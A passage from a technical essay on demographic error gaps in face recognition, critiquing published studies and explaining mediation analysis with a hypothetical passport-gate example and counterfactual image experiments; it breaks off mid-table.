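This rule can discard good evidence. ArcFace's FNMR was 16.7% for Asian people and 6.8% for everyone else, but Terhörst and colleagues declared the result not valid because the controls also differed, at 6.0% and 7.2%. The controls differed in the opposite direction from the real groups, so sample size had made errors look rarer in the smaller group, Asian people. Dividing each group's FNMR by that of its controls widens the gap from about 2.5-fold to about threefold. An auditor would do better to correct for the controls than to discard the comparison.

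These control groups are random draws from the whole collection and match the real groups only in size, so we can't use them to tell whether Asian people's photographs were blurrier or their labels less accurate. Checking that requires controls that also match the real groups in composition, such as in their mix of image quality and number of images per person.

### Matched sets in which the gap survived

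Matching photographs for appearance doesn't always close the gap between men and women. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, built a test set that controls head pose, brightness and image quality. *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition* (Kurz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that men still had a 4.86% higher rate of correctly matched genuine pairs on this set. This is compatible with the hair results, since a sharp, well-lit frontal portrait can still have hair over half the face.

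Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, tried to match faces on all features at once. They used software that generates realistic faces from a long list of numbers. For each real celebrity photograph, they found the numbers that best reproduced it, then paired photographs of women and men whose numbers were close. Age, skin colour, pose and smiling became much more similar between the groups, without the researchers having to choose those features in advance.

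With all three matchers, images of the same person were farther apart for women than for men, and this gap grew after the photographs were matched for appearance. In the full collection, the men were older and had darker skin on average, and such differences may have hidden part of the gap.

This result is limited because Singh and colleagues could not balance makeup, which hardly any of the male celebrities wore. They also used just 1,000 images, two per celebrity, and chose each person's second image mainly to be about as hard to match as their partner's second image. A woman could therefore have long hair and lipstick in one picture and neither in the other.

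### Searching for photographs without a gap

Kurz and colleagues had software search for features that make the gap disappear, whereas the usual procedure is to choose a feature first and then check the gap. They concluded that the gap probably comes from social norms about how women and men look, not from biology.

They used the same celebrity photographs and the same two matchers as Terhörst and colleagues, with labels for 40 attributes other than gender, age and ethnicity. Many attributes go together, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, so they merged the most closely related ones, which left 27. A combination is a list of requirements, for example "no glasses and no grey hair". Forty attributes that can each be required, forbidden or ignored allow about 12 billion billion combinations, far too many to try. The search therefore builds them up gradually:

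1. Take one requirement and keep only pairs of photographs in which both images meet it.
2. Calculate the error rates for women and men, and reject the requirement if it doesn't make them more equal than in the full collection.
3. Rank the remaining requirements by fairness, overall accuracy and the number of genuine pairs left, and keep the best few.
4. Add another requirement to each of these and repeat, up to a fixed limit.

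The fairness measure, called iGARBE, is based on the Gini coefficient. For two groups with error rates $x_w$ and $x_m$, it reduces to

$$G(x) = \frac{|x_w - x_m|}{x_w + x_m}, \qquad \text{iGARBE} = 1 - \left[\alpha\, G(\text{FMR}) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\text{FNMR})\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on false matches, and a score of 1 means perfect equality.

The search found combinations with almost no gap between men and women. ArcFace's FNMR went from 6.8% for men and 7.8% for women to 5.9% for both among people who were not chubby and did not have blond, grey or black hair. FaceNet's went from 33.3% for men and 42.7% for women to about 41% for both.

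The fairness score appears to ignore false matches. With $\alpha$ set to 0.4, the published FNMRs alone reproduce the scores of both baselines and all 20 best combinations to within 0.001. This is probably because Kurz and colleagues gave women and men separate thresholds, each with an FMR of 1 in 1,000. At an ordinary shared threshold, women could still get many more false matches than men.

The larger problem is that the search selects on the outcome. Filtering on a single attribute gave ArcFace fairness scores from 0.705 to 0.996, depending on the attribute. When the gap varies that much, a long search will find some combinations where it happens to be near zero, whether or not they include the cause of the gap. The best single requirement for ArcFace was brown hair, which is an implausible reason for women's errors. The best combination doesn't require men to be clean-shaven or women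 to be without makeup.

The worst score for any single attribute, 0.705, came from requiring both women and men to lack a cluster of typically feminine features, including makeup, earrings and wavy hair. If shared appearance removes the gap, this should have been one of the fairest comparisons. It used only about 25,000 genuine pairs, but the search would have rejected it regardless of sample size.

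Age may explain some of the successful combinations. Many of them exclude grey hair, baldness, receding hairlines or double chins, which are all more common in older people. Terhörst and colleagues found that FaceNet's FNMR was 39% for young people and 29% for others. If the men in this collection are older on average than the women, as Singh and colleagues found in another set of celebrities, these filters mostly remove men who are easy to recognise. Consistent with this, men's FNMR was higher than in the full collection in 18 of the 20 best combinations. In FaceNet's best combination, it rose by 7.6 percentage points while women's fell by only 1.7. Part of the gap could then be due to the ages of the celebrities chosen, which have little to do with how women wear their hair.

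The conclusion about biology doesn't follow either. The 40 attributes include face shape, nose size, cheekbones, baldness and beards, all of which depend at least partly on biology. Even if matching on them reliably closed the gap, we couldn't tell whether social or biological differences had caused it.

The remaining photographs may also not be typical. For ArcFace, the best combination kept fewer than a tenth of the 12.3 million genuine pairs. The labels are largely automatic, and the search drops images in which a required label is unclear, so it probably favours sharp, frontal faces.

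Kurz and colleagues searched for the combinations and scored them on the same photographs and labels, with no separate data to confirm them. Their only cross-check was to try each matcher's combinations on the other matcher. All ten found with ArcFace improved FaceNet's fairness, though none brought it as close to equality as FaceNet's own best combination. Two of the ten found with FaceNet made ArcFace less fair than it had been on the full collection. These results are some evidence that the combinations capture more than noise, but the two matchers share a network design and training data, so they may also share weaknesses.

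The auditor could make the search sounder by dividing the people into two halves, looking for combinations in one half, and testing the few best once in the other. The auditor could also run the search on randomly assigned labels to see how much of the gap it can remove by chance.

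## Dividing a gap into direct and indirect effects

Matched photographs can show that a gap shrinks when women and men look alike in some respect. Airports and suppliers often want a number as well, such as the share of the gap that comes from makeup. Mediation analysis can estimate that share, but only after someone defines what "comes from makeup" means.

In a hypothetical test of a passport gate, the tester records for every genuine pair whether the traveller's makeup differs between the passport photo and the gate photo.

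| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which makeup differs | 40% | 5% |
| FNMR when makeup is the same | 1.5% | 1% |
| FNMR when makeup differs | 5% | 3% |
| Overall FNMR | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The gap is 1.8 percentage points. Makeup differs more often within women's image pairs than within men's, and a difference also raises FNMR more for women (3.5 points) than for men (2 points).

### Four effects

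Statisticians define direct and indirect effects with *potential outcomes*, the results that would occur under conditions that may not arise. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the FNMR of group $a$ (1 for women, 0 for men) if makeup differed in all of its pairs ($m = 1$) or in none ($m = 0$). Let $M(a)$ be group $a$'s actual pattern of makeup differences. Then $Y(1, M(0))$ is the FNMR women would have if makeup differed in their pairs as often as in men's. It equals 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.675%.

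| Effect | Definition | Plain reading | Size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | The whole gap | 1.8 |
| Controlled direct | $Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)$ | The gap if makeup differed in nobody's pairs, or in everybody's | 0.5 or 2.0 |
| Natural direct | $Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | The gap if women had men's pattern | 0.575 |
| Natural indirect | $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$ | The fall in women's FNMR if they had men's pattern | 1.225 |

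*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins, an epidemiologist. Robins and Sander Greenland described the natural effects in 1992, and Pearl gave them their current names in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). They are called "natural" because the mediator keeps a pattern that really occurs instead of taking one fixed value for everybody.

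Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

The controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect. Subtracting it from the gap leaves 1.3 points if makeup is set to differ in nobody's pairs and −0.2 points if it is set to differ in everybody's. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when the mediator affects the groups differently. Some statisticians still prefer the controlled effect because, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports, they think researchers should define only quantities that some experiment could reveal. No experiment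 can reveal what makeup a particular woman would have worn if she had been a man.

### Two correct answers

Giving women the men's pattern removes 1.225 of the 1.8 points, so makeup accounts for 68% of the gap. But the auditor could equally give men the women's pattern, which would raise men's FNMR from 1.1% to 1.8%. Makeup would then account for 0.70 points, or 39% of the gap.

Both answers are correct. When the mediator is a simple yes or no, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, show that the indirect effect is a product of two numbers. One is how much more often makeup differs in women's pairs. The other is the harm that a difference does, which the auditor can take from either group:

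$$(0.40 - 0.05) \times 3.5 = 1.225 \qquad\qquad (0.40 - 0.05) \times 2 = 0.70$$

The answers would agree if makeup did the same harm in both groups. They differ because of the interaction between gender and makeup.

Two hypothetical repairs would together close the gap. One gives women the men's makeup pattern, and the other improves the matcher until it handles women's pairs as well as men's with the same makeup status. If the airport changes the makeup pattern first, that removes 1.225 points and the better matcher removes the remaining 0.575. If it improves the matcher first, that removes 1.1 points and the makeup change removes the remaining 0.70. The amounts depend on the order because either repair also removes the extra harm that makeup does to women, and that reduction is counted under whichever repair comes first.

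VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* summarises, reports this shared part separately:

| Part of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Neither mediation nor interaction | 0.5 |
| Interaction only | 0.075 |
| Mediation and interaction together | 0.525 |
| Mediation only | 0.70 |

The two answers differ by exactly these 0.525 points. The points are due to the combination of makeup and the matcher, much as the camera and the old face detector together caused the failures at the kiosk.

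*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) calls the choice of reference group arbitrary and proposes a "marginal" direct effect instead. The choice is less arbitrary when someone has a particular fix in mind. If an airport plans to ask travellers to match the makeup in their passport photo, it should look at the 1.225 figure, because women's pairs would change most. Without such a plan, it should publish both figures.

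The result also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. A makeup difference multiplies FNMR by similar amounts for women (3.3) and men (3). As ratios, the two indirect effects are 1.73 and 1.64, so much of the disagreement between 68% and 39% comes from measuring in percentage points.

### What the older regression method does

Most people who have met mediation analysis have met the version that Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. It fits three linear regressions, in which $T$ is the group, $M$ the mediator and $Y$ the outcome:

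$$Y = \alpha_1 + \beta_1 T + \varepsilon_1$$
$$M = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 T + \varepsilon_2$$
$$Y = \alpha_3 + \beta_3 T + \gamma M + \varepsilon_3$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the total effect, $\beta_3$ the direct effect and $\beta_2\gamma$ the indirect effect. As *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* notes, an analyst can also get the indirect effect by subtracting $\beta_3$ from $\beta_1$, which gives the same result in this simple model.

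The third equation has a single $\gamma$ for both groups, which is right only if makeup does the same harm to women and men. At the invented gate the harm differs, so the estimated $\gamma$ falls between the two effects. With equal numbers of women's and men's pairs, $\gamma$ is 3.25 points and makeup explains 63% of the gap. With nine men's pairs for every woman's, $\gamma$ drops to 2.54 and makeup explains 49%. The estimates differ only because the tester recruited a different mix of women and men, since the gate and its travellers are the same in both cases.

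Adding a term $\kappa TM$ to the third equation fixes this. The indirect effect is then $\beta_2\gamma$ with men as the starting point and $\beta_2(\gamma + \kappa)$ with women, which gives the earlier values of 0.70 and 1.225.

Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that there is a total effect. Imai and colleagues point out that this is unnecessary, because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel each other out. Suppose changes in makeup raise women's FNMR and shaving off beards raises men's by the same amount. An auditor who found no gap and stopped there would miss two problems that the airport might be able to fix.

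According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, the method traditionally required a continuous outcome, but a false non-match either happens or doesn't. Researchers often use logistic regression for yes/no outcomes, but its coefficients describe odds, and the method's arithmetic can give wrong results with them. Suppose half of the pairs in each group are blurry, and FNMR is 20% for men and 50% for women in sharp pairs, and 80% and 94% in blurry ones. Women's odds of an error are about four times men's in both kinds of pair, but only 2.6 times men's overall. Blur is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't mediate the gap. But adding it to the regression changes the coefficient for gender, so an analyst who subtracts one coefficient from the other will report an indirect effect that doesn't exist.

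This distortion is tiny when errors are as rare as they are at the gate, but another remains. A makeup difference multiplies the odds of an error by about 3.5 for women and 3.1 for men. These ratios are so similar that an auditor might well find no interaction in a logistic regression, and might then assume there is only one answer in percentage points, when there are still two. It is safer to use the regression to predict each group's FNMR under each makeup pattern, and then apply the definitions to those predictions.

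### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

Demographers and economists had been doing similar arithmetic for decades. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to differences in composition and a part due to differences in the rates within each category. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published versions that use regression to divide wage gaps. Economists call the part due to different characteristics "explained" and the rest "unexplained".

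At the gate, the explained part is 1.225 points using women's error rates and 0.70 using men's, as before. Kitagawa's method averages the two groups' rates and gives 0.96 points, or 53% of the gap. This avoids choosing one group's rates, but the result doesn't match either order of repair.

The same calculations can support different claims. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) objects that the Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder decompositions aren't designed to answer causal questions. It also objects to ordinary mediation analysis, which divides up the causal effect of belonging to a group, because it is disputed whether race or gender can have such an effect. An auditor is usually asking the equalising question, which requires the effect of makeup on the gap to be causal but allows the gap to be an observed difference.

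Jackson and VanderWeele show that an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can answer that question if the researcher controls for whatever confounds the mediator. But analysts use the name for more than one calculation. According to *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019), the regression version equalises the mediator between the groups overall, while a common reweighting version equalises it only among people who are alike on every other variable. If the mediator is camera angle, the regression version corresponds to moving the camera for short travellers, while the reweighting version corresponds to giving short women the same bad angle as short men.

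The word "unexplained" can also mislead. The 0.575 points that remain at the gate after equalising makeup include the effects of hair, height and everything else the tester didn't measure. Suppliers and critics would need further evidence to attribute this remainder to biology or algorithmic bias.

### What has to be true

All these figures treat the difference between pairs with and without a makeup difference as the *effect* of makeup. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, list the assumptions behind natural effects. In terms of the gate, and after controlling for whatever the tester has measured:

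- Nothing else influences both a pair's group and its errors.
- Nothing else influences both makeup differences and errors.
- Nothing else influences both group and makeup differences.
- What makeup a person would have under one group label says nothing more about their errors under the other. This usually fails when group affects something that in turn affects both makeup and errors.

The assumptions about group can easily fail if the test set is badly composed. If the women are younger than the men, as in some celebrity collections, age may affect both makeup and errors, and the auditor has to adjust for it. For the equalising question at a real gate, the effect of travellers' ages counts as part of the gap, and the assumption about makeup and errors matters most.

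That assumption is doubtful here, because photographs taken further apart in time may also differ more in makeup. Suppose makeup has no effect on women's errors, and FNMR is 1% for pairs with a recent passport photo and 6% for pairs with an old one. If the passport photo is old in 10% of the pairs without a makeup difference and 80% of the pairs with one, their FNMRs will be 1.5% and 5% respectively, as in the table. The analysis would still attribute 68% of the gap to makeup. This case is extreme, but a weaker link between photo age and makeup differences would also inflate makeup's share.

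An earlier analysis of the survey used in Jackson and VanderWeele's wage study found that controlling for test scores reduced the wage gap between black and white men by 72%. It had not controlled for childhood circumstances, which affect both test scores and wages. When Jackson and VanderWeele adjusted for these, they found that equalising test scores removed 66% of the gap, so the bias in the earlier estimate was fairly small.

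Passports carry a date of issue, so the auditor can compare pairs with similar intervals between the photographs. But gender may also affect the interval, since women who change their surname on marriage may get a new passport sooner. If so, the interval is affected by gender and also confounds the relationship between makeup and errors, which violates the fourth assumption. Imai and colleagues note that the natural effects can't generally be recovered in this situation. Assuming that the controlled direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator would solve the problem, but that assumption fails at this gate, where the effect is 0.5 points at one level and 2.0 at the other.

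A better option is for the auditor to imagine assigning makeup to women at random, following the men's pattern, instead of asking what makeup each woman would have worn as a man. Ding and VanderWeele point out that this question doesn't need the fourth assumption, although the auditor still has to control for the interval. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) takes this approach to the gender pay gap in western Germany.

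Errors in the makeup labels cause a different problem by making the indirect effect look smaller. Suppose the software labels 80% of pairs correctly, regardless of group or whether makeup differs. It would then report a makeup difference in 44% of women's pairs and 23% of men's. The apparent harm to women from a makeup difference would fall from 3.5 points to 2.0, because each category would include many pairs that belong in the other. Makeup would seem to explain 24% of the gap instead of 68%, and the auditor would wrongly count the difference as part of the direct effect.

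Labels that are less accurate for one group can bias the result in either direction. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) found that people's ratings of skin tone depended on the race of the person pictured, in ways that image lightness could not explain, and on the race of the rater. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022) found that methods for scoring face image quality strongly favoured white people, while general-purpose image quality measures were less biased. Some face quality methods are also trained on how well a recognition model performs on an image. A low score may then partly mean that the image is hard to match, in which case poor quality will seem to explain recognition errors only because the score already reflects them.

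Correlated mediators are a problem even with perfect labels. If women always changed their hair and makeup together, an analysis of makeup alone would attribute 1.225 points of the gap to makeup, and an analysis of hair alone would attribute the same 1.225 points to hair. These add up to 2.45 points, more than the entire 1.8-point gap. No calculation on these photographs could separate the two effects, because no pair would differ in only one of them. The auditor could still treat "changed appearance" as a single mediator and report 1.225 points for the two combined.

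### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Nobody can prove from the data that there are no hidden confounders, but an auditor can work out how strong one would have to be to overturn the result. Ding and VanderWeele's method needs only two numbers. Take the more cautious answer, in which women's makeup pattern would multiply men's FNMR by 1.64, from 1.1% to 1.8%. Suppose nobody recorded the interval between the photographs. The two numbers are:

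- $s$, the largest factor by which the interval changes men's FNMR among pairs with the same makeup status
- $r$, the largest factor by which some interval is more common in men's pairs than in women's pairs with the same makeup status

$r$ can be above 1 even if the intervals are the same for women and men overall. Makeup differences are rare among men, so the few men's pairs that have one may be unusually far apart in time. Looking only at pairs with a makeup difference can therefore create a link between gender and interval, called collider bias.

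The most that the hidden cause could have inflated the result is the bounding factor:

$$B = \frac{r \times s}{r + s - 1}$$

If old photographs triple the error rate ($s = 3$) and $r$ is 1.5, then $B$ is about 1.29, and men's FNMR with women's makeup pattern would be at least 1.8% ÷ 1.29 = 1.4%. The indirect part would be at least 0.30 points instead of 0.70, or 17% of the gap instead of 39%. To reduce the indirect part to zero, both $r$ and $s$ would have to exceed 1.64, and the larger would have to be at least 2.66.

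Whether that is reassuring depends on the hidden cause. Ageing has a strong effect on false non-matches, so an $s$ of 3 is easy to believe. An $r$ above 1.64 seems less likely if women and men renew their passports equally often, but the auditor should check this in a sample of passports. The calculation assumes that the hidden cause is equally common in both groups overall. To allow for sampling error, the auditor should repeat the calculation with the lower confidence limit in place of 1.64.

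Ding and VanderWeele apply the method to a genetic variant linked to lung cancer. Carrying two copies multiplied the risk by 1.72 through paths other than how much people smoked, and explaining this away would take one association of at least 2.83. They add that if $r$ were no more than 1.40, $s$ would have to be at least 11.47. But no value of $s$ would then be enough, because $B$ can never exceed the smaller of $r$ and $s$, so the direct effect is harder to explain away than they suggest.

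The method assumes the worst case at every level of the mediator. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) derives bounds that allow the strength of confounding to vary between levels. These bounds should be more useful for mediators with many values, such as image quality.

### Rerunning the matcher

Mediation analysis was developed mainly to study people, who are hard to test twice. Imai and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the second report made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about public order. They could choose which report each student saw, but not how much each student cared about public order, and the students' politics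 may have influenced both this concern and their tolerance of the Klan.

A matcher is much easier to work with. It will compare the same two faces again after somebody has changed the makeup in one of them, and the first comparison normally has no effect on the second. An auditor can therefore measure the effect of makeup by intervention, and needs to observe only the link from group to appearance in the world:

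1. At the gate, count how often makeup differs in women's pairs and in men's.
2. Take a sample of pairs from each group and make a second version of each with the makeup changed, either by photographing the person again on the same day or by editing the image.
3. Run the matcher on both versions at the gate's own threshold, which gives the four FNMRs in the table.
4. Multiply the difference in step 1 by the harm in step 3, once with women's figures and once with men's.

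The interval between the photographs can no longer mislead anyone, because it is the same in both versions of a pair. The auditor also learns which women the makeup affects. This matters if the women who change their makeup most are also the ones whose matches suffer most, since an average over all women would then understate the harm at the gate. (Researchers who study language models apply the same idea to components inside a neural network.)

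Label errors now affect only the first step. With labels that are 80% accurate, the measured difference between women and men is 21 points instead of 35, so makeup seems to explain 0.735 points of the gap. This is below the correct value of 1.225, but much closer than the 0.43 from the purely observational analysis. Labels with 80% accuracy shrink the difference to 60% of its true size (0.8 − 0.2). If a check by eye confirms that accuracy, the auditor can divide 21 by 0.6 to recover the true difference of 35 points.

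Step 1 alone can sometimes rule out an indirect effect, because a feature that is equally common in both groups can't carry one. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared all the measures in an international standard for face image quality across age, gender and skin tone. Only two varied considerably, both with skin tone. If the same were true at the gate, most of the standard's measures could explain little of a group gap through indirect effects. They could still contribute directly if the same level of a measure harmed recognition more for one group, as poor light does at airport C.

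Rerunning tests the matcher but not the steps before it, so testing a mediator that makes the camera or detector fail requires new photographs. The altered image must also differ from the original only in makeup. *CounterFace* (2024), which presents a set of synthetic faces for such tests, stresses how much the results depend on keeping other features fixed. Rerunning also can't produce a male version of a woman, so estimating the direct effect still requires comparing different people.

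### The closest studies of face recognition

The method suits face recognition well, but no published study appears to have used it to divide a matcher's group gap into natural direct and indirect effects. Regressions like those from the Homeland Security volunteer tests estimate the association with race or gender that remains after adjusting for other features, but they don't calculate how much of the gap passes through each feature.

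The closest work to a formal analysis is a competition, described in *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020). The organisers scored face verification systems with a measure that they derived from a causal diagram. Gender and skin colour were the protected attributes. Age group, head pose, glasses, face size and whether the picture came from a video were "legitimate" attributes, and the measure ignores any gap that arises because these are distributed differently across groups. For each combination of legitimate attributes, the organisers compared every group's accuracy with that of the best group, and averaged the results.

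This is effectively an averaged controlled direct effect, with no accompanying indirect effect. The average gives every combination the same weight, however rare it is. For the invented gate, equal weights would give a direct effect of 1.25 points, halfway between 0.5 and 2.0, although makeup differs in far fewer than half of the pairs. The organisers justify ignoring glasses by saying that people can easily take them off, but that reason doesn't apply to age, which they also ignore. To their credit, they say that the diagram expresses ethical views rather than findings, so that the public can dispute it.

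Atzori, Fenu and Marras (2022) come closest to separating direct from indirect effects in *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics*, using regression. They trained ten matchers and related each person's error rates to 20 characteristics, including gender, ethnicity, age, makeup, facial hair, glasses and blur. Makeup and facial hair were correlated with false matches. But with the other characteristics held fixed, only smiling and glasses were significantly related to false matches for all five of the best matchers. Makeup and facial hair overlap so much with gender that it is hard to separate their effects from those of gender using regression.

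In Baron and Kenny's terms, Atzori and colleagues fitted the third equation but not the second, so they have no estimate of the indirect effect. Their model has no interactions, and they acknowledge that the cause could be gender itself or the makeup and beards that go with it. They also averaged each characteristic over a person's photographs, so someone who wears heavy makeup in half of them can get the same value as someone who wears light makeup in all of them. This hides the differences *between* photographs that probably cause false non-matches. They set the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which gave even the best matcher an FMR of about 3%. That is roughly thirty times what a passport gate would normally allow, so different characteristics may matter at a gate.

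*GANDiff FR* (2025) does publish a full set of shares for computer-generated faces, attributing 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to head pose and 27% to facial expression. Its formula adds the three with no interaction term. But the paper also reports that side lighting harms results more for darker skin. This is an interaction between lighting and group, so the 42% could change with the choice of reference group, just as 68% becomes 39% at the gate. The shares also add up to exactly 100%, so none of the bias is attributed to a direct effect or to any feature that the researchers didn't vary.

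## Changing one feature of the face or image at a time

Rerunning a matcher on altered pictures works only if a single feature changes at a time. Researchers have tried to do this with real makeup, digitally added sunglasses and blur, and computer-generated faces.

### The same women before and after makeup

In 2012 Antitza Dantcheva, Cunjian Chen and Arun Ross collected pictures from YouTube makeup tutorials, which show the same person before and after makeup. They summarise the experiment in *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013). They used four pictures of each of 99 women, two before makeup and two after. With four face matchers, they compared pictures of the same woman in which neither, both or only one showed makeup.

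They report the results for a commercial matcher as an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same. This rate was substantially higher when only one picture in a pair showed makeup than when both or neither did. For another of the four matchers, *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) gives an equal error rate of 3.78% without makeup and 15.89% with it, presumably when only one picture showed it.

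A difference in makeup matters more than makeup itself because the matcher scores how far apart two embeddings are. Makeup in only one picture shifts only that embedding, but the same makeup in both shifts both embeddings in much the same way, so they stay close together. Similar makeup in both pictures may even help. In a study of 50 people that Rathgeb and colleagues describe, correct identifications rose from about 85% without makeup to about 95% with moderate makeup. So a woman who wears heavy makeup every day, including for her passport photo, may have less trouble at the gate than one who wears it occasionally.

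The tutorials don't perfectly isolate the effect of makeup. Both "before" pictures presumably come from the start of a video and both "after" pictures from the end, so the mixed pairs also include anything else that changed in between. According to West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset* page, hairstyles changed drastically in a few cases. The researchers therefore also added makeup digitally to portraits of 51 women, which kept the hair and lighting the same.

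Three of the four matchers also used hand-designed measures of skin and face texture, which neural networks have since replaced. Rathgeb and colleagues expected the networks to handle makeup better, but said researchers still had to test this.

The experiment is good evidence that makeup can cause errors, at least with those matchers. It doesn't show that makeup causes the gap between women and men in any particular dataset, because it included no men, and a dataset in which each woman looks the same in every picture would contain few mixed pairs.

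### Sunglasses in one picture or both

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, made a similar comparison by using a commercial photo app to add sunglasses to 15,088 portraits of 575 white women and 687 white men. They searched for each person in a gallery of earlier portraits of people of the same sex and race, once with sunglasses on the search image and once without.

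Sunglasses lowered the scores between pictures of the same person about as much as strong blur did. The effect was nearly identical for the two sexes: one measure of how far the scores moved was 0.191 for women and 0.190 for men. So sunglasses, like poor light at airport A or B, cause errors for everyone and would cause a gap between groups mainly if one group wore them more often.

Adding sunglasses to all the gallery pictures as well recovered about 38% of the lost accuracy. Making the two pictures alike helps, but the eyes are still hidden. Matching makeup seems to work better than matching sunglasses, perhaps because makeup leaves more of the face visible to compare.

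### Faces that exist only in software

Photo apps can add glasses, but changing someone's apparent race or age requires a face generator like the one Singh and colleagues used. Such a generator turns lists of numbers into faces, and similar lists produce similar faces. Researchers can therefore look for a direction of change in the numbers that makes faces look gradually older, for example, and adjust a face's numbers in that direction. In 2020 Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed using such generators to test software that classifies single faces by attributes such as gender.

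Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to pairs of faces in 2023:

1. They generated 100,000 faces, labelled them by race and gender with existing software, and found the directions along which those labels changed.
2. They turned each of 1,000 random starting faces into six versions: a white, a black and an East Asian woman, and a man of each group. A human annotator kept 300 sets that looked realistic and fitted the intended groups. An algorithm then picked 100 sets with varied face shapes.
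3. They varied one feature at a time in each of the resulting 600 faces. They turned the head by 15 and 30 degrees to each side, lit the face from four directions, and changed age and expression by two steps each way. With the original faces, this made 10,200 images.
4. They blanked out everything except the head.
5. They formed 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 meant to show two people of the same race and gender.
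6. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements and averaged the other five. This average, in place of a true identity, decided whether the pair counted as genuine or impostor.
7. They removed the 2% of pairs that included a very fake-looking face, and ran three research matchers on the rest.

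(Sixteen variants of 600 faces make only 9,600 pairs, so the 12,000 apparently include each original face paired with itself four times. No matcher should fail on those, which would make every group's FNMR about a fifth too low but should hardly affect comparisons between groups.)

Liang and colleagues plotted FNMR against FMR for each group as the threshold changed. They describe these patterns in the curves:

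| Feature varied | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | Racial gaps in all three matchers. One was much worse on black women. |
| Lighting | Fairly even, but one matcher was worse on black and East Asian women. |
| Expression | All three were most accurate on white men. |
| Age | All three were least accurate on black men. One was much better on white people than on the others. |

White women and men had the lowest error rates overall, while the gap between women and men was less consistent. The trends were similar when the hair was removed, so hair is unlikely to explain the racial gaps in these pictures.

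Pose and expression changed the similarity scores more than age and lighting did. This ranking depends on the size of each change, and no common scale exists for comparing a 30-degree turn with a lamp on the left. The lighting test varied the light's direction and didn't underexpose anyone, so it provides little evidence about the problem that Cook and colleagues found at the kiosks.

The experiment shows the effect of turning a head fairly clearly, because the matcher gets nearly the same picture before and after. The effect of race is much less clear, because an edit that changes race changes many features at once. The design does show that a gap between groups can remain when every group gets the same mix of poses, lighting and expressions.

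That gap could still come from the generator. If it was trained on few black faces, it might generate them with less variety. Images meant to show two different black women would then look alike, and we would wrongly blame the matcher for confusing them.

The human judgements are the main safeguard against this. Liang and colleagues found no statistical differences between groups in how similar people considered the pairs. This is reassuring but hardly decisive, because the judges often disagreed. Their scores for a pair typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than one step between adjacent answers. Liang and colleagues also couldn't ensure that the judges came from different parts of the world, and people are usually better at telling apart faces from their own group. If most judges were poor at telling black faces apart, some of the errors attributed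 to the matchers on those faces would actually be the judges' errors.

### Making good pictures look like police pictures

Blur and low resolution are easier to produce than a convincing change of race. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) still uses synthetic faces but studies image quality. The researchers generated 50,000 faces, sorted them by race and gender with the labelling tool FairFace, and removed the children and some unusable images. They then drew galleries of 167 faces with roughly the racial mix of the United States.

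In each of 256 repetitions, they searched for 167 faces, 83 of which were in the gallery. They changed the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution of the images of these faces by varying amounts, and counted every gallery face that passed a fixed threshold.

False negatives increased as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. Black and East or South Asian women generally had the highest rates, and the gaps between groups widened. False positives mostly did the opposite. They were most common near full quality, where black people and especially black women had the highest rates and white men often had the lowest, and these gaps narrowed as quality fell. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions that could produce many false positives. (The paper's discussion says that both kinds of error increase with degradation, which contradicts its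 own results.)

The earlier bell curves can show how the gaps might move in opposite directions. Suppose that impostor scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and genuine scores average 6 and 5.5, with a threshold of 3. Degradation then lowers every score by one point:

| | FMR, A / B | FNMR, A / B |
|---|---|---|
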